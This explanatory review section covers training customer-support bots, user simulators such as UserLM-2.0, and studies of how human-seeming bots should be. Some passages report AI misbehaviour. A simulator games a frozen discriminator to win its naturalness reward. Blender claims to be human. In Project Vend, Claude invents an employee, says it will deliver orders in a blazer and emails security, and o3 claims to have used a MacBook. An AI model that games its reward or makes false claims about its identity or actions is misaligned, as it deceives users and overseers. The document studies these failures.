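The reward did not measure human-likeness, yet the simulated user became more human-like. One likely reason is that programs trained only by imitation make mistakes that few people make, such as giving the same destination three times or failing to notice when the other speaker does. In related tests on new kinds of booking, reinforcement learning cut the simulated user's rate of repeating details from 10.1% to 1.5%, and the system's rate of wrong answers from 37% to 9.5%.

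The judges read these conversations between two programs but did not take part in them. The last question also asked about three qualities at once, so a judge who preferred a dialogue only for its efficiency would still have counted as finding it more natural. The result is good evidence that training on the task need not make a conversation less natural, but weaker evidence about what real users would enjoy.

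OpenAI compared imitation with human feedback for a general assistant, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Engineers first trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate answers that hired labellers had written. Labellers then ranked four to nine of the models' answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from their rankings. The engineers set the reward model's scale so that the labellers' own answers scored zero on average. A positive score therefore meant that an answer was rated higher than the average human-written one.

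Raters preferred the models trained with this feedback to those that only imitated the written answers. During the imitation stage, the model began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, as measured by its predictions of unseen ones, but further passes still improved its human ratings. The DeepMind group had similarly found that the agents that best predicted people in the Playroom were not the most helpful.

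Raters can recognise work that is better than their own, as with the towers in the Playroom. They can also reward flattery, so training a system on their approval risks making it sycophantic.

### UserLM-2.0: copying the user

Simulated passengers used to train an airline's bot have to say what real passengers would, in much the same way. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (October 2026), Gul, Laban and colleagues released UserLM-2.0, a language model that plays the user in conversations with an AI assistant. It copies users rather than operators, but the researchers use the same proxy for naturalness, treating behaviour as natural if a discriminator can't tell it from that of recorded people.

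Imitating humans is easier to defend as a goal for a simulated user than for a simulated operator, because a simulated user is supposed to have real users' faults. About a third of real users' messages only repeat something they have already said. UserLM-2.0 repeats itself almost exactly as often, which counts as a success. The same repetition would be a fault in a support bot, even if the bot learned it from human operators.

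Earlier simulators were either ordinary assistants asked to pretend to be a user or models trained to imitate what users wrote. The assistants kept to the task, but they wrote unusually polished messages and gave too much away at once. Two of them revealed 70% to 77% of their requirements in the first message, while real users revealed 56%. The models trained by imitation sounded like real users but wandered off the task.

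Gul and colleagues' own imitation model, trained on conversations from the public WildChat collection, had the second weakness. It conveyed only 76% of the requirements it should have, and 18.6% of its messages mentioned none of them, compared with 6.9% of real users' messages. An older imitation model often did worse, and in one example it ended the conversation before stating all its requirements.

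This may be because behavioural cloning scores one message at a time, given a real conversation up to that point. A user is likely to write "Can you make it shorter?" whether or not they still have three requirements to state, and the loss does not track those requirements. Errors can also compound, since a simulator that has drifted from the task continues from its own earlier messages. If a simulated passenger asks about legroom but never mentions the connection, every message may be plausible even though the conversation is useless as a test of rebooking.

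The team therefore used the imitation model as a starting point and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The reward for a whole conversation was

reward = quality · (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Each part deals with a particular failure:

- Quality is 0 if the simulator recites its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise. A zero cancels the whole reward.
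- Coverage is the share of the requirements that the simulator has conveyed, as judged by another language model. The judge has a detailed list, but the simulator gets only a vague summary, so it can't score well by paraphrasing its instructions.
- Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator gives the user's messages at least an even chance of being real, and 0 otherwise.
- Termination is +0.2 for ending the conversation once everything has been said and −0.2 for ending it too soon.

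Gul and colleagues call a conversation valid if it passes their test of naturalness, has no quality fault, ends properly and covers at least 80% of the requirements. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the team's own imitation model and 14.1% for the best simulator from other researchers. The share of UserLM-2.0's messages that mentioned no requirement fell to 4.3%, slightly below that of real users.

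It still handles complicated requests poorly. With one requirement, 91% of its conversations were valid, but with seven, only 13% were, compared with 82% for real users. A family whose cancelled flight affects a connection, a hotel and a wheelchair booking could easily have seven requirements.

### Fooling a classifier

The team also tried training the discriminator once and then freezing it. The simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. Its conversations fell within a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that the discriminator accepted as human.

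When training UserLM-2.0, the engineers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of its new examples came from the latest conversations and half from earlier ones, so the simulator could not easily return to a strategy that had fooled the discriminator before. Christiano's Eva had to train against all of Arthur's past strategies for the same reason.

| Simulated user | Passes as natural | Strictest detector's score | Natural and on task |
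|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompted assistant (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 10.2% | 0.3 | 6.7% |
| Imitation only | 68.2% | 25.3 | 27.8% |
| Task rewards, no naturalness reward | 42.0% | 6.6 | 20.7% |
| Task rewards, frozen discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8 | 7.8% |
| Task rewards, language model as judge (1 to 5) | 14.0% | 1.0 | 10.5% |
| Task rewards, retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| Real users | 100% | 96.4 | 80.2% |

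(The strictest detector's score is the average probability, in per cent, that it gave to the messages being real.)

The simulator passed as natural much less often when trained with the frozen discriminator than with no naturalness reward. Using a language model's naturalness ratings as the reward was almost as harmful. Adding a poor measure of naturalness to the reward can therefore make an agent less natural than leaving naturalness out.

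Retraining solved that problem, but the 71.8% figure overstates the result because a conversation passed if any one of three detectors gave it at least a 50% chance of being real. Gul and colleagues trained the first detector against each simulator separately and the second against all of them together. The third was Pangram, a general detector of AI-written text.

UserLM-2.0 raised the pass rate by only 3.6 percentage points over imitation alone, so most of the gain in valid conversations came from staying on task. It was also easier to recognise as a machine with two of the three detectors. The strictest detector's average score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 and the second's from 50.7 to 36.1, while Pangram's rose from 50.7 to 59.2. The team say that they improved task adherence without sacrificing naturalness, which is true of the pass rate but not of the stricter detectors' scores. They acknowledge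 that making the simulator more natural than the imitation model it started from remains unsolved.

Another of their experiments shows even more clearly that fooling a classifier is different from being natural. When they removed the rewards for coverage and termination, the pass rate rose to 81.2%, the highest of any simulator. Yet the strictest detector gave the same conversations, on average, only a 2.7% chance of being real.

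A classifier learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. That may be something a person would notice, such as an oddly formal request, or something nobody would, such as a typical number of words. At first, the team's discriminator could see the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, and it identified the simulated conversations perfectly from differences in the assistants' writing styles, without learning anything about users. An agent that fools one classifier has learned to avoid the signs that classifier uses, but another classifier may use different ones.

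An agent that no discriminator could distinguish from a human would be human-like, but whether its behaviour suited the occasion would depend on who was in the recordings. The team measured naturalness with detectors because human judges are expensive and differ in how well they spot machine text, so the scores don't include anyone's impression of talking to UserLM-2.0.

### Speech models trained on recorded conversation

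On the telephone, timing matters as well as wording. People pause, interrupt, and say "mm-hm" while the other person is talking. Older voice systems wait for silence before replying. A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, and learns from recorded conversations when to do each.

Moshi is a well-known example. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it as a model that handles its own speech and the user's as two parallel streams and can respond in about a fifth of a second. It also predicts the text of what it is about to say, which improves its language.

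Training a model like this requires recordings that keep each speaker on a separate track, but few exist. *DialogueSidon* (2026) reports that this is partly why such models still lag behind human conversation. A standard collection of telephone calls has about 2,000 hours, while leading speech generators train on millions of hours of ordinary recordings. *F-Actor* (2026) describes real conversation as preferable, but no large collection of real speech had the necessary quality and labels. It uses 2,164 hours of synthetic dialogue instead, so the only interruptions its model can learn to copy are artificial.

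*Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) comes closest to copying operators. It trains a model on ordinary audio, then on 344 hours of two-track conversation, including 115 hours of video calls in which people played travel agents and customers. The rest included casual chats and consultations, so the model probably learned more about how Japanese speakers take turns than about booking travel. An airline that records its operators and callers on separate tracks would have unusually suitable data for this kind of training.

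Copying the timing of human speech can also cause problems. *Does Your Voice Assistant Remember?* (2025) found that Moshi sometimes stayed silent when it should have answered a question. The researchers suggest this happens because Moshi has no strict turns to follow. Another possible reason is that each person in a recorded conversation is silent much of the time, so silence may often be a safe prediction, as doing nothing was for the agents in the Playroom.

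Developers have therefore begun to add a second training signal to speech models too. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses AI-generated preferences, with separate rewards for sensible content, audio quality, intelligibility and consistent emotion. In *SteerDuplex* (2026), supervised training gave the model most of its ability to follow instructions about what to say and how to say it, and reinforcement learning refined how it interacted. The model still sometimes gave up its turn too early. The researchers recommend checking for this separately, because a call can succeed overall even if the agent keeps stopping mid-sentence.

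Designers may also want to choose whose timing to copy. *Reference-Guided Turn-Taking Style Transfer for Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models* (2026) describes how to steer Moshi and two related models towards one person's turn-taking, using a five-minute reference recording. Such a method could in principle let an airline make its bot wait as long as a particular operator does before replying, without retraining it.

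Simulated callers can score higher than real ones. Raters gave the spoken user simulator in *SpokenUS* (2026) an average of 4.06, compared with 3.67 for recordings of people with the same goals. *SpokenUS* attributes this to the simulator's training for the role of user, which made it ask for help and express itself more consistently than the crowd workers. Poor telephone sound and unfamiliar accents may also have lowered the human score. A bot trained only with such simulated callers would be badly prepared for passengers who mumble, change their minds or forget to say where they are going.

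## Transcript studies: human sentences a machine cannot truthfully say

Some of what operators say is true only when a person says it. An airline operator writes "I checked with my manager, and we can waive the fee" after talking to a manager. A bot trained by behavioural cloning learns to write the same sentence before waiving a fee, whether or not it has a manager to ask. A discriminator won't catch the false statement, because a real operator would write the same thing. Most other faults of imitation come from inaccurate copying, but this one gets worse as the bot imitates operators more accurately.

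### How common the sentences are

Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources. Seven were collections of human writing, most of them popular for training chatbots, and two were chatbot output. In each exchange, "Robot R" replied to "you". Crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 whether R could truthfully say the reply, and whether they would be comfortable with it. More than half the surveys failed checks for careless answers, which left 880 exchanges with about four ratings each. A reply counted as possible if its mean and median ratings were both at least 3.

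| Source of the replies | Impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| Personas written for training chatbots | about half |
| Blender, a chatbot trained on human conversation | about a third |
| Crowd workers getting to know each other | about 30% |
| Reddit | about 20% |
| Conversations based on Wikipedia articles | about 14% |
| Sympathetic listening, or asking for charity donations | about 10% each |
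| Booking restaurants and similar tasks | almost none |

The booking conversations are the closest to an airline's, but the people in them were playing the part of a booking system, while real operators sympathise and mention their own travels. The raters also judged what a machine could say in principle. Some machines could truthfully say "I've booked your table", but the sentence is false if the bot has no access to the bookings. The same probably applies to "I checked with my manager". So the survey is a poor guide to how many false statements a copied support chat would contain.

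Imagining R with a body made little difference to the ratings. Some raters pictured R as a futuristic humanoid robot and others as a chatbot on a phone or smart speaker. Excluding the booking conversations, the average rating for possibility was 3.62 for the humanoid and 3.48 for the chatbot. The comfort ratings were nearly identical, at 3.60 and 3.61. Gros and colleagues had expected a larger effect. When raters clearly explained a low score, their most common reason was that machines don't have feelings or preferences, which applies to humanoids as well as chatbots.

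### "Are you a robot?"

The hesitations in Google Duplex's voice could mislead a listener without the system ever stating anything false. A bot trained on human conversation may say outright that it is human, because people truthfully say no when asked if they are robots.

Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, collected 2,720 ways of asking "Are you a robot?". They added 3,400 sentences that need a different answer, such as "Do you know about robotics?", and 680 ambiguous ones. A classifier based on the language model BERT correctly labelled 95.5% of the test sentences and 89.5% of a fresh set from new crowd workers. Recognising the question was therefore already feasible in 2021.

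The researchers then put 100 phrasings of the question to existing systems.

| System | Confirmed it was a machine | Said it was human |
|---|---|---|
| Blender | 8 | 70 |
| Blender, given a chatbot persona | 43 | 28 |
| Google Assistant | 35 | 0 |
| Amazon Alexa | 15 | 2 |

Most of the other replies were evasive, incoherent or some form of "I don't know". In 25 of them, Blender with the chatbot persona said both that it was a machine and that it was human. The researchers chose the phrasings for variety, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary users would get such replies. Gros and colleagues think Blender's denials probably come from real people's denials in its training data. The comparison with Alexa and Google Assistant can't establish this, since those systems differ from Blender in many other ways.

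Ninety-six crowd workers also rated possible answers for appropriateness. "I am a chatbot" averaged 6.3 out of 7, and "I am human" averaged 2.9. If naturalness means fitting the setting, then "I am human", the answer any human operator would give, is one of the least natural answers a bot can give.

### Copying answers from people who know more

The bot without a baggage screen lacks a fact about one passenger. A bot can also lack general facts that experienced operators know, such as a partner airline's rules on surfboards. Training it on their answers may teach it those rules. Many researchers suspected that this training also teaches the bot to answer other questions confidently even when it has to guess.

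In a controlled test for *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first asked Google's language model PaLM 2-S factual questions, such as where a place is. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly in many samples under ten different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on equally large sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts.

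The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and became worse at answering questions it used to get right. In the most extreme case, when the researchers trained it only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the facts it had known best fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

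A simple formula fitted the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer correctly in training, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact did slightly more harm than learning a known one did good. There was also harm, though less, on kinds of questions absent from the training data.

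The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the facts in the training set were unknown, the ordinary model answered every test question and got at most 43% right. The model trained with "I don't know" answers answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. So out of every 100 questions, it gave about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the ordinary model. An airline should generally prefer the second model, because a passenger who hears "I don't know" can ask somebody else, while one who is given the wrong surfboard rule doesn't discover the mistake until the airport.

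Gekhman and colleagues used only one model and only short questions. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three models from the Qwen and Llama families. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned new facts, but stayed level when the training set contained only known facts. The basic effect is well established for short factual questions.

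### Guessing or interference

It is less clear that the models had learned to guess. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. If training on unknown facts taught the model to answer regardless of what it knew, both kinds of name should have reduced its accuracy by similar amounts. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names, but by at most 4 with the codes. Names that mixed real pieces with code produced a drop between the two.

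They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already stored in the network. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the network represents the two names in similar ways. This is good evidence that interference matters, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing, since a model might learn to guess about places with ordinary names and not connect that with strings of code. Their measure also counts only questions the model could answer before training, and an airline would worry at least as much about questions its bot could never answer.

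Evidence on those questions fits the guessing account better. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from a public collection of crowd-written conversations. They made three versions of the training data, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, that differed only in how many of the answers' factual claims the model already knew. They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people.

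| Known share of the factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims that evidence supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| None | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one whose answers stayed within its knowledge often refused to answer. Training therefore seems more likely to have taught the models when to answer than to have damaged their stored facts. The test is weakened, though, because answers in the version with no known claims were also shorter, and because the researchers used only one model and one collection of conversations.

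Both teams offer remedies. Kaplan and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier snapshot of itself. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Becker and colleagues rewrite the human answers. For each factual claim, another language model writes five questions, and the model in training answers each of them twice. If it can't recall the claim consistently, the rewrite leaves the claim out. Evidence supported 56.2% of the resulting model's claims in the biographies, compared with 36.0% after ordinary training. But the model refused 252 times instead of 4, and it made only about half as many supported claims in total.

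None of these studies used support chats, and an airline would do better to give its bot a searchable copy of the rules than to teach it the rules through old conversations. Still, the results are a good reason not to train a bot on expert answers that it cannot know or look up.

### The shopkeeper in a blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a machine that invented facts and spoke as if it were a person. For about a month in 2025, the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. It chose stock, set prices and dealt over Slack with customers, who were Anthropic employees. For a time, it told them to send payments to an account that did not exist.

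On 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment. Although its instructions had stated from the start that it was "a digital agent", it then wrote that it had signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it could not wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

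Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general explanation. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of human writing, which requires it to simulate many characters, most of them human. Later training selects and refines one character, the assistant, but some human traits remain. The paper cites the blazer and OpenAI's o3, which sometimes said it had run code on its own MacBook.

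If their account is right, such claims come from imitating people in general, not from imitating shopkeepers or support staff. This is plausible, but nobody has traced the blazer claim to anything in the training data, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. In *The persona selection model*, a short version of the essay, Anthropic also sees some truth in the simpler explanation that assistants seem human because developers train them to chat warmly. The episode vividly illustrates the problem, but it isn't evidence that copying operators causes it.

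### Removing the false sentences

A designer could run every reply through a filter before the user sees it. Gros and colleagues trained classifiers on their ratings for this purpose. One of the best caught 84% of the replies that raters considered impossible for a machine, but only 41% of the replies it flagged were ones the raters considered impossible. The researchers considered scores like these too low for real use. The scores were low partly because the raters often disagreed; even perfect knowledge of their votes would have given only 87% accuracy. A current language model would probably do better. But the words alone don't show whether the bot has consulted a manager, so a filter would need to check the sentence against a record of what the bot has done.

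Rewriting the training chats keeps the useful part of a reply. For example, "I checked with my manager, and we can waive the fee" could become "The rules let me waive the fee", provided that is true. The airline could also make the original sentence true by having the bot check such requests with a human supervisor.

Gros and colleagues would prefer to avoid the problem when collecting data. They advise that hidden wizards should know to act like machines, and that people who rate replies should know a machine is speaking. Hidden wizards acting like machines is a drawback in other respects, but it is an advantage here.

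Telling the model that it is a machine helps, but not enough. The chatbot persona made Blender deny being a machine less often, but didn't stop it. In a small test with deliberately awkward messages, the largest version of GPT-3 still gave replies that raters considered impossible about 17% of the time, even with a prompt that described it as an AI assistant. These models are old, and their rates shouldn't be applied to new ones. But the shopkeeper's instructions also told it what it was, so a designer would be wise to train the model not to make such claims and test whether it does, as well as telling it in the prompt that it is a machine.

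The law now requires some of this honesty. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act's transparency rules on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Companies that break them risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (John, *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August*, 2026). California passed a narrower law in 2018 which, according to Gros and colleagues, made it illegal for a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to make a sale or influence a vote. An airline may dislike such rules, because disclosure can reduce sales. Even with disclosure, a passenger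 who knows that the agent is a machine may still believe that it checked with a manager.

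## Preference tests: do people like what seems human?

How human an agent seems is related to how much people like it, but people quite often prefer the version that seems less human. Researchers have tested this by varying how human a voice, a written reply or a car's driving seems and asking people which version they like. An airline that has removed every false sentence from its bot's replies therefore still has to decide how human the bot should seem, and it can't assume that customers will prefer the closest possible copy of its operators.

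### Voices on a service call

Girard and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to the airline's problem. They took 120 short turns from role-played calls in which trained actors improvised as representatives of airlines, banks, hotels and other businesses. Six commercial speech systems spoke the same words in eight voices each. In every trial, a listener heard what the caller had just said, then two agents giving the same reply. The researchers asked half of the 654 listeners which agent sounded more like a real person, and the other half which one they would rather talk to. They did not tell listeners whether either agent was human.

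In one of the two experiments, listeners compared an actor's original recording with a synthetic voice. They chose the synthetic voice as the more human in 19% of trials but preferred it in 36%. They judged every system less human than the actors, but they preferred the best-liked one, made by Cartesia, about as often as the actors, in 49% of trials.

Part of the rise from 19% to 36% may come from disagreement among listeners. People probably differ more about who they would like to talk to than about who sounds real, and varied or careless choices pull any average towards 50%. The 49% could likewise mean that some listeners firmly preferred the machine and others the actor. But inconsistent choices alone would shrink the gaps between systems without changing their order, and the order changed in the other experiment, which compared the systems with each other.

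| Speech system | Chosen as more human | Preferred to talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

(Each figure is the chance that a listener would choose the system over an average one.)

The change for ElevenLabs could be due to chance, but the other three changes are statistically significant. An airline that tested only for human-likeness would rank Deepgram well above Google, even though listeners tended to prefer talking to Google's voices. The remaining two systems changed little between the two questions. Cartesia was at or near the top on both, and OpenAI was at the bottom.

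These results also partly favour human-likeness, since listeners still preferred the actors in 64% of trials. Faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses were associated with both sounding human and being preferred, so an engineer who made those changes to a voice might well improve it on both measures. Girard and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Baird and others, which found that people tend to like synthetic speech more when it sounds more human. Human-likeness is therefore a reasonable guide for improving a poor voice, but it is less reliable for choosing between good ones.

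Pitch variation was the only feature of delivery that mattered significantly more for preference than for human-likeness, which fits the example of the bored but human-sounding representative. Voices within a system also differed about three-quarters as much as the systems did, so an airline that tried one voice from each supplier could easily pick the wrong supplier.

Girard and colleagues tried three neural networks that other researchers had trained to predict listeners' naturalness ratings, but none predicted which agent people would rather talk to. On two of them, agents with higher scores were less likely to seem human, and all three gave the actors lower scores than every synthetic system. An engineer who used such a score as a reward could train the voice to sound less like an operator without making it more pleasant.

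Both agents spoke words that a person had improvised, so the test covered only how the voices sounded. The replies were short, typically 14 words, and listeners may tire of a lively voice over ten minutes. The listeners had no problem of their own to solve, so they could say which agent they would like to talk to but not whether the conversation had helped them.

### The tone of written replies

Text has no pitch or pauses, but it can still sound more or less like somebody talking. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured this with a score called HumT. They used GPT-2, an old and small language model, to estimate how likely a reply is after "He said" or "She said" compared with "It said":

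HumT = ln[ P("He said" or "She said" + reply) / P("It said" + reply) ]

A score of 0 means the two are equally likely, and 0.69 means the versions with a person are twice as likely. "Hello!" scores above zero, while computer code scores below it. To check the measure, Cheng and colleagues had four students label texts as human-like or not, and those labeled human-like had significantly higher scores.

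Cheng and colleagues then applied this measure of human-likeness to five preference datasets, in which people had compared replies to the same prompt. In all five, the preferred replies scored lower on average. The largest gap was only 4%, in PRISM, which covers about 1,500 people in 75 countries. PRISM has many questions about contested values, and they suggest that people particularly dislike a machine giving personal opinions on such matters. For greetings, the preferred replies scored 3% higher, but this difference was not statistically significant.

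One of the five collections, UltraFeedback, records the preferences of an AI model, so it is weak evidence of what people like. The other four record people's choices but can't isolate the effect of tone. Replies that sounded less human also tended to be longer and more analytical, so people may have chosen them for their content. In some cases the human-sounding reply was false. When a user asked two chatbots their age, one said it was 30 and the other said it was an AI, and the user preferred the second. Raters had similarly objected to claims that a machine can't truthfully make.

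A better test of tone is to change it deliberately. Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 model on 500 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply sounded less human, drawn from three of the collections, including UltraFeedback. People then compared its replies with the original model's on 500 prompts where the new version sounded clearly less human. They preferred the new version for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, a difference small enough to be chance. Sounding less human therefore had little or no effect on which model people preferred.

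The people who preferred the less human version said it was less wordy and got to the point. Some also objected to a machine apologizing, since it has no feelings. Those who preferred the original called it friendly, personable or engaging. Airline passengers would presumably divide the same way over a bot that opens with "Oh no, what a horrible day you're having!"

HumT doesn't capture much of what makes an operator's behaviour human. "The next flight to Lisbon leaves at 14:10" could come from a timetable, so it would probably get a low score even if an operator had typed it. If operators write in that style, a bot could copy them perfectly and still score low. HumT doesn't measure whether a reply fits what the passenger said earlier, how quickly it arrives or whether the bot can do what it promises. It uses only the first 300 characters of a reply, where pleasantries tend to be.

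Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, paired real answers from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with AI-written answers to the same questions. A hundred people judged every pair, saying which answer seemed more likely to have a human author and which they would be more inclined to like or endorse. There were three kinds of AI answer. The model wrote the first kind without help and the second after seeing a real answer as an example. For the third, a program found passages that explained too much and rewrote them.

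| AI-written answer | Seemed more human than the real one | Preferred to the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Written without help | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| Written after seeing a real answer | 25.4% | 63.4% |
| Over-explained passages rewritten | 31.1% | 67.4% |

People evidently could prefer an answer without thinking it was human. Preference still rose slightly as the AI answers became more human-like, but the rise is within the margins of error and may be due to chance. It may also mean that people like some human qualities, such as leaving the obvious unsaid, and that the AI's answers were better in other ways that mattered more. Zhang and colleagues put both questions on the same screen, so people's response to one may have influenced their response to the other. Girard and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each listener only one question.

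### A bot called Jamie

Many companies make a support bot seem human by giving it a name and a face, which is much cheaper than copying an operator's behaviour. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with about 200 people online. They imagined that a new camera had arrived broken and that its replacement would come too late for a trip. To make half of them angry, their version of the story also included a delayed delivery, a long wait on hold and a series of unhelpful representatives.

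They then took their complaint to one of two chatbots. One called itself the Automated Customer Service Center. The other was "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a picture and referred to itself as "I". Both asked the same questions, mostly with menus, and ended by promising that a representative would be in touch. A repeat of the experiment used a story meant to make people sad. The figures are average satisfaction ratings out of five stars.

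| Customer's mood | Automated Customer Service Center | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

The difference for neutral customers could be due to chance, but the other two differences are statistically significant. So two passengers on the same cancelled flight might want different bots if one is furious and the other is upset about missing a funeral.

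Crolic and colleagues explain that angry customers react this way because a name and a face lead people to expect a more capable agent, and angry people are quicker to blame and punish it when it falls short. Their later experiments support this explanation, since the human-like bot did not hurt angry customers' opinion of the company when it solved the problem, and hurt it less when they expected less of the bot beforehand. Hadi (2019), in *Humanizing Chatbots*, reports that angry customers rated the company 3.52 out of 7 after dealing with the human-like bot and 4.12 after the standard one.

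Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 chats between a telecommunications company's customers and its chatbot, which had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page listing its likes and dislikes. Every customer talked to the same bot, so they counted how often customers used its name, as a sign that they were treating it as a person. Among customers who used angry words, those who used the name more gave lower ratings. This agrees with the experiments but is much weaker evidence, because only 7.5% of the chats had a rating, and an angry customer who keeps typing the bot's name may be more annoyed to begin with.

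A larger study complicates the explanation. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested chatbots with different degrees of human-like design and sociable conversation on 2,400 people in several countries. The most human-like version seemed more human to users, but no more intelligent or competent, so it is less clear why a human manner should raise expectations. The two results can both be right, since what people expect from a bot called Jamie may differ from what they think of a bot they have used. The effects on engagement and trust also varied between countries, so one design may not suit all of an international airline's passengers.

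The important limitation for a designer who copies operators is that Jamie had a human name but could not arrange a faster delivery or a refund, as an operator could have. The experiments are a good reason not to make a weak bot seem human. They provide much less evidence about a bot that can rebook a flight as well as the operators can, because such a bot might meet the expectations that its human manner creates.

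### Friendly guides and hovering editors

A bot can copy an operator's friendliness without pretending to be a person. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 312 people asked a chatbot for directions to an embassy on a map of an imaginary city. The chatbot was either warm and encouraging or brief and curt, but it described the same route in both styles. Another 158 people got written instructions instead.

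People who had the friendly chatbot were more satisfied with the conversation, at 101.9 compared with 95.9 on a scale from 19 to 133. They also found the embassy more often, 76% of the time compared with 62%. But the two groups barely differed in how much they agreed that the conversation "felt natural and human-like", averaging 5.12 and 4.92 out of 7, a difference that could be chance. Friendliness thus raised satisfaction without a detectable gain in naturalness, although the question didn't measure naturalness separately from human-likeness.

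The design of the comparison favoured the friendly version in some ways. The satisfaction questionnaire, taken from research on conversations between people, asked whether the chatbot had wanted to get to know the user and whether the two could laugh together. The researchers also told the direct version to be curt and never to suggest a clarification, which is worse service than most operators give. An airline can conclude that passengers would rather not deal with a rude chatbot, but not that they would prefer a warm one to one that is polite and brief.

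The people with written instructions found the embassy most often. They had an advantage because the instructions included details that the chatbots gave only on request, such as how many towers the right castle had. Still, a passenger who has to ask the right question may be worse off than one with a good web page. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied with the conversation than others but less likely to find the embassy, so satisfaction was a poor measure of how well the chatbot had helped them.

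Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, copied people more literally, though they wrote rules instead of training a policy. They asked eight colleagues to act as editors while a researcher typed an essay, and noted how often the editors made suggestions and how they moved their cursors. They then built these habits into an AI writing assistant. Forty-eight people each wrote a short opinion piece with one of three versions of the assistant, then briefly tried the other two. Their ratings of the assistant as a partner, where higher is better, were as follows.

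| How the assistant worked | Average rating as a partner |
|---|---|
| Made suggestions only when asked | 76.3 |
| Made suggestions while the person wrote | 64.7 |
| The same, with a cursor that moved and typed like a person's | 77.4 |

The most human-like version scored about the same as the least human-like one, and the version in between scored worst. Yin and colleagues suggest that when an assistant interrupts like a person, people expect it to communicate like one too, and that the cursor partly met this expectation. With only 16 people in each group, the pattern could easily change in a larger study.

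The interviews are more informative than the scores. Participants generally said that the unprompted suggestions and the moving cursor felt more human, and some compared it to working with a colleague in Google Docs. But many also felt watched, hurried or distracted. One participant stopped mid-sentence to see what the assistant would do next. The assistant had access to the text but not the writer's plan, so it often suggested something the writer was about to add anyway. An assistant that imitates a support operator would have the same problem with a passenger who was still typing the second half of a question.

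The cursor did help by showing people where the assistant was working, so they could write somewhere else. A simple marker in the margin might do this just as well without making anybody feel watched. Some participants also disliked having human colleagues hover over their writing, so a perfect copy of a human editor would reproduce something they disliked.

### Passengers who don't want their own driving

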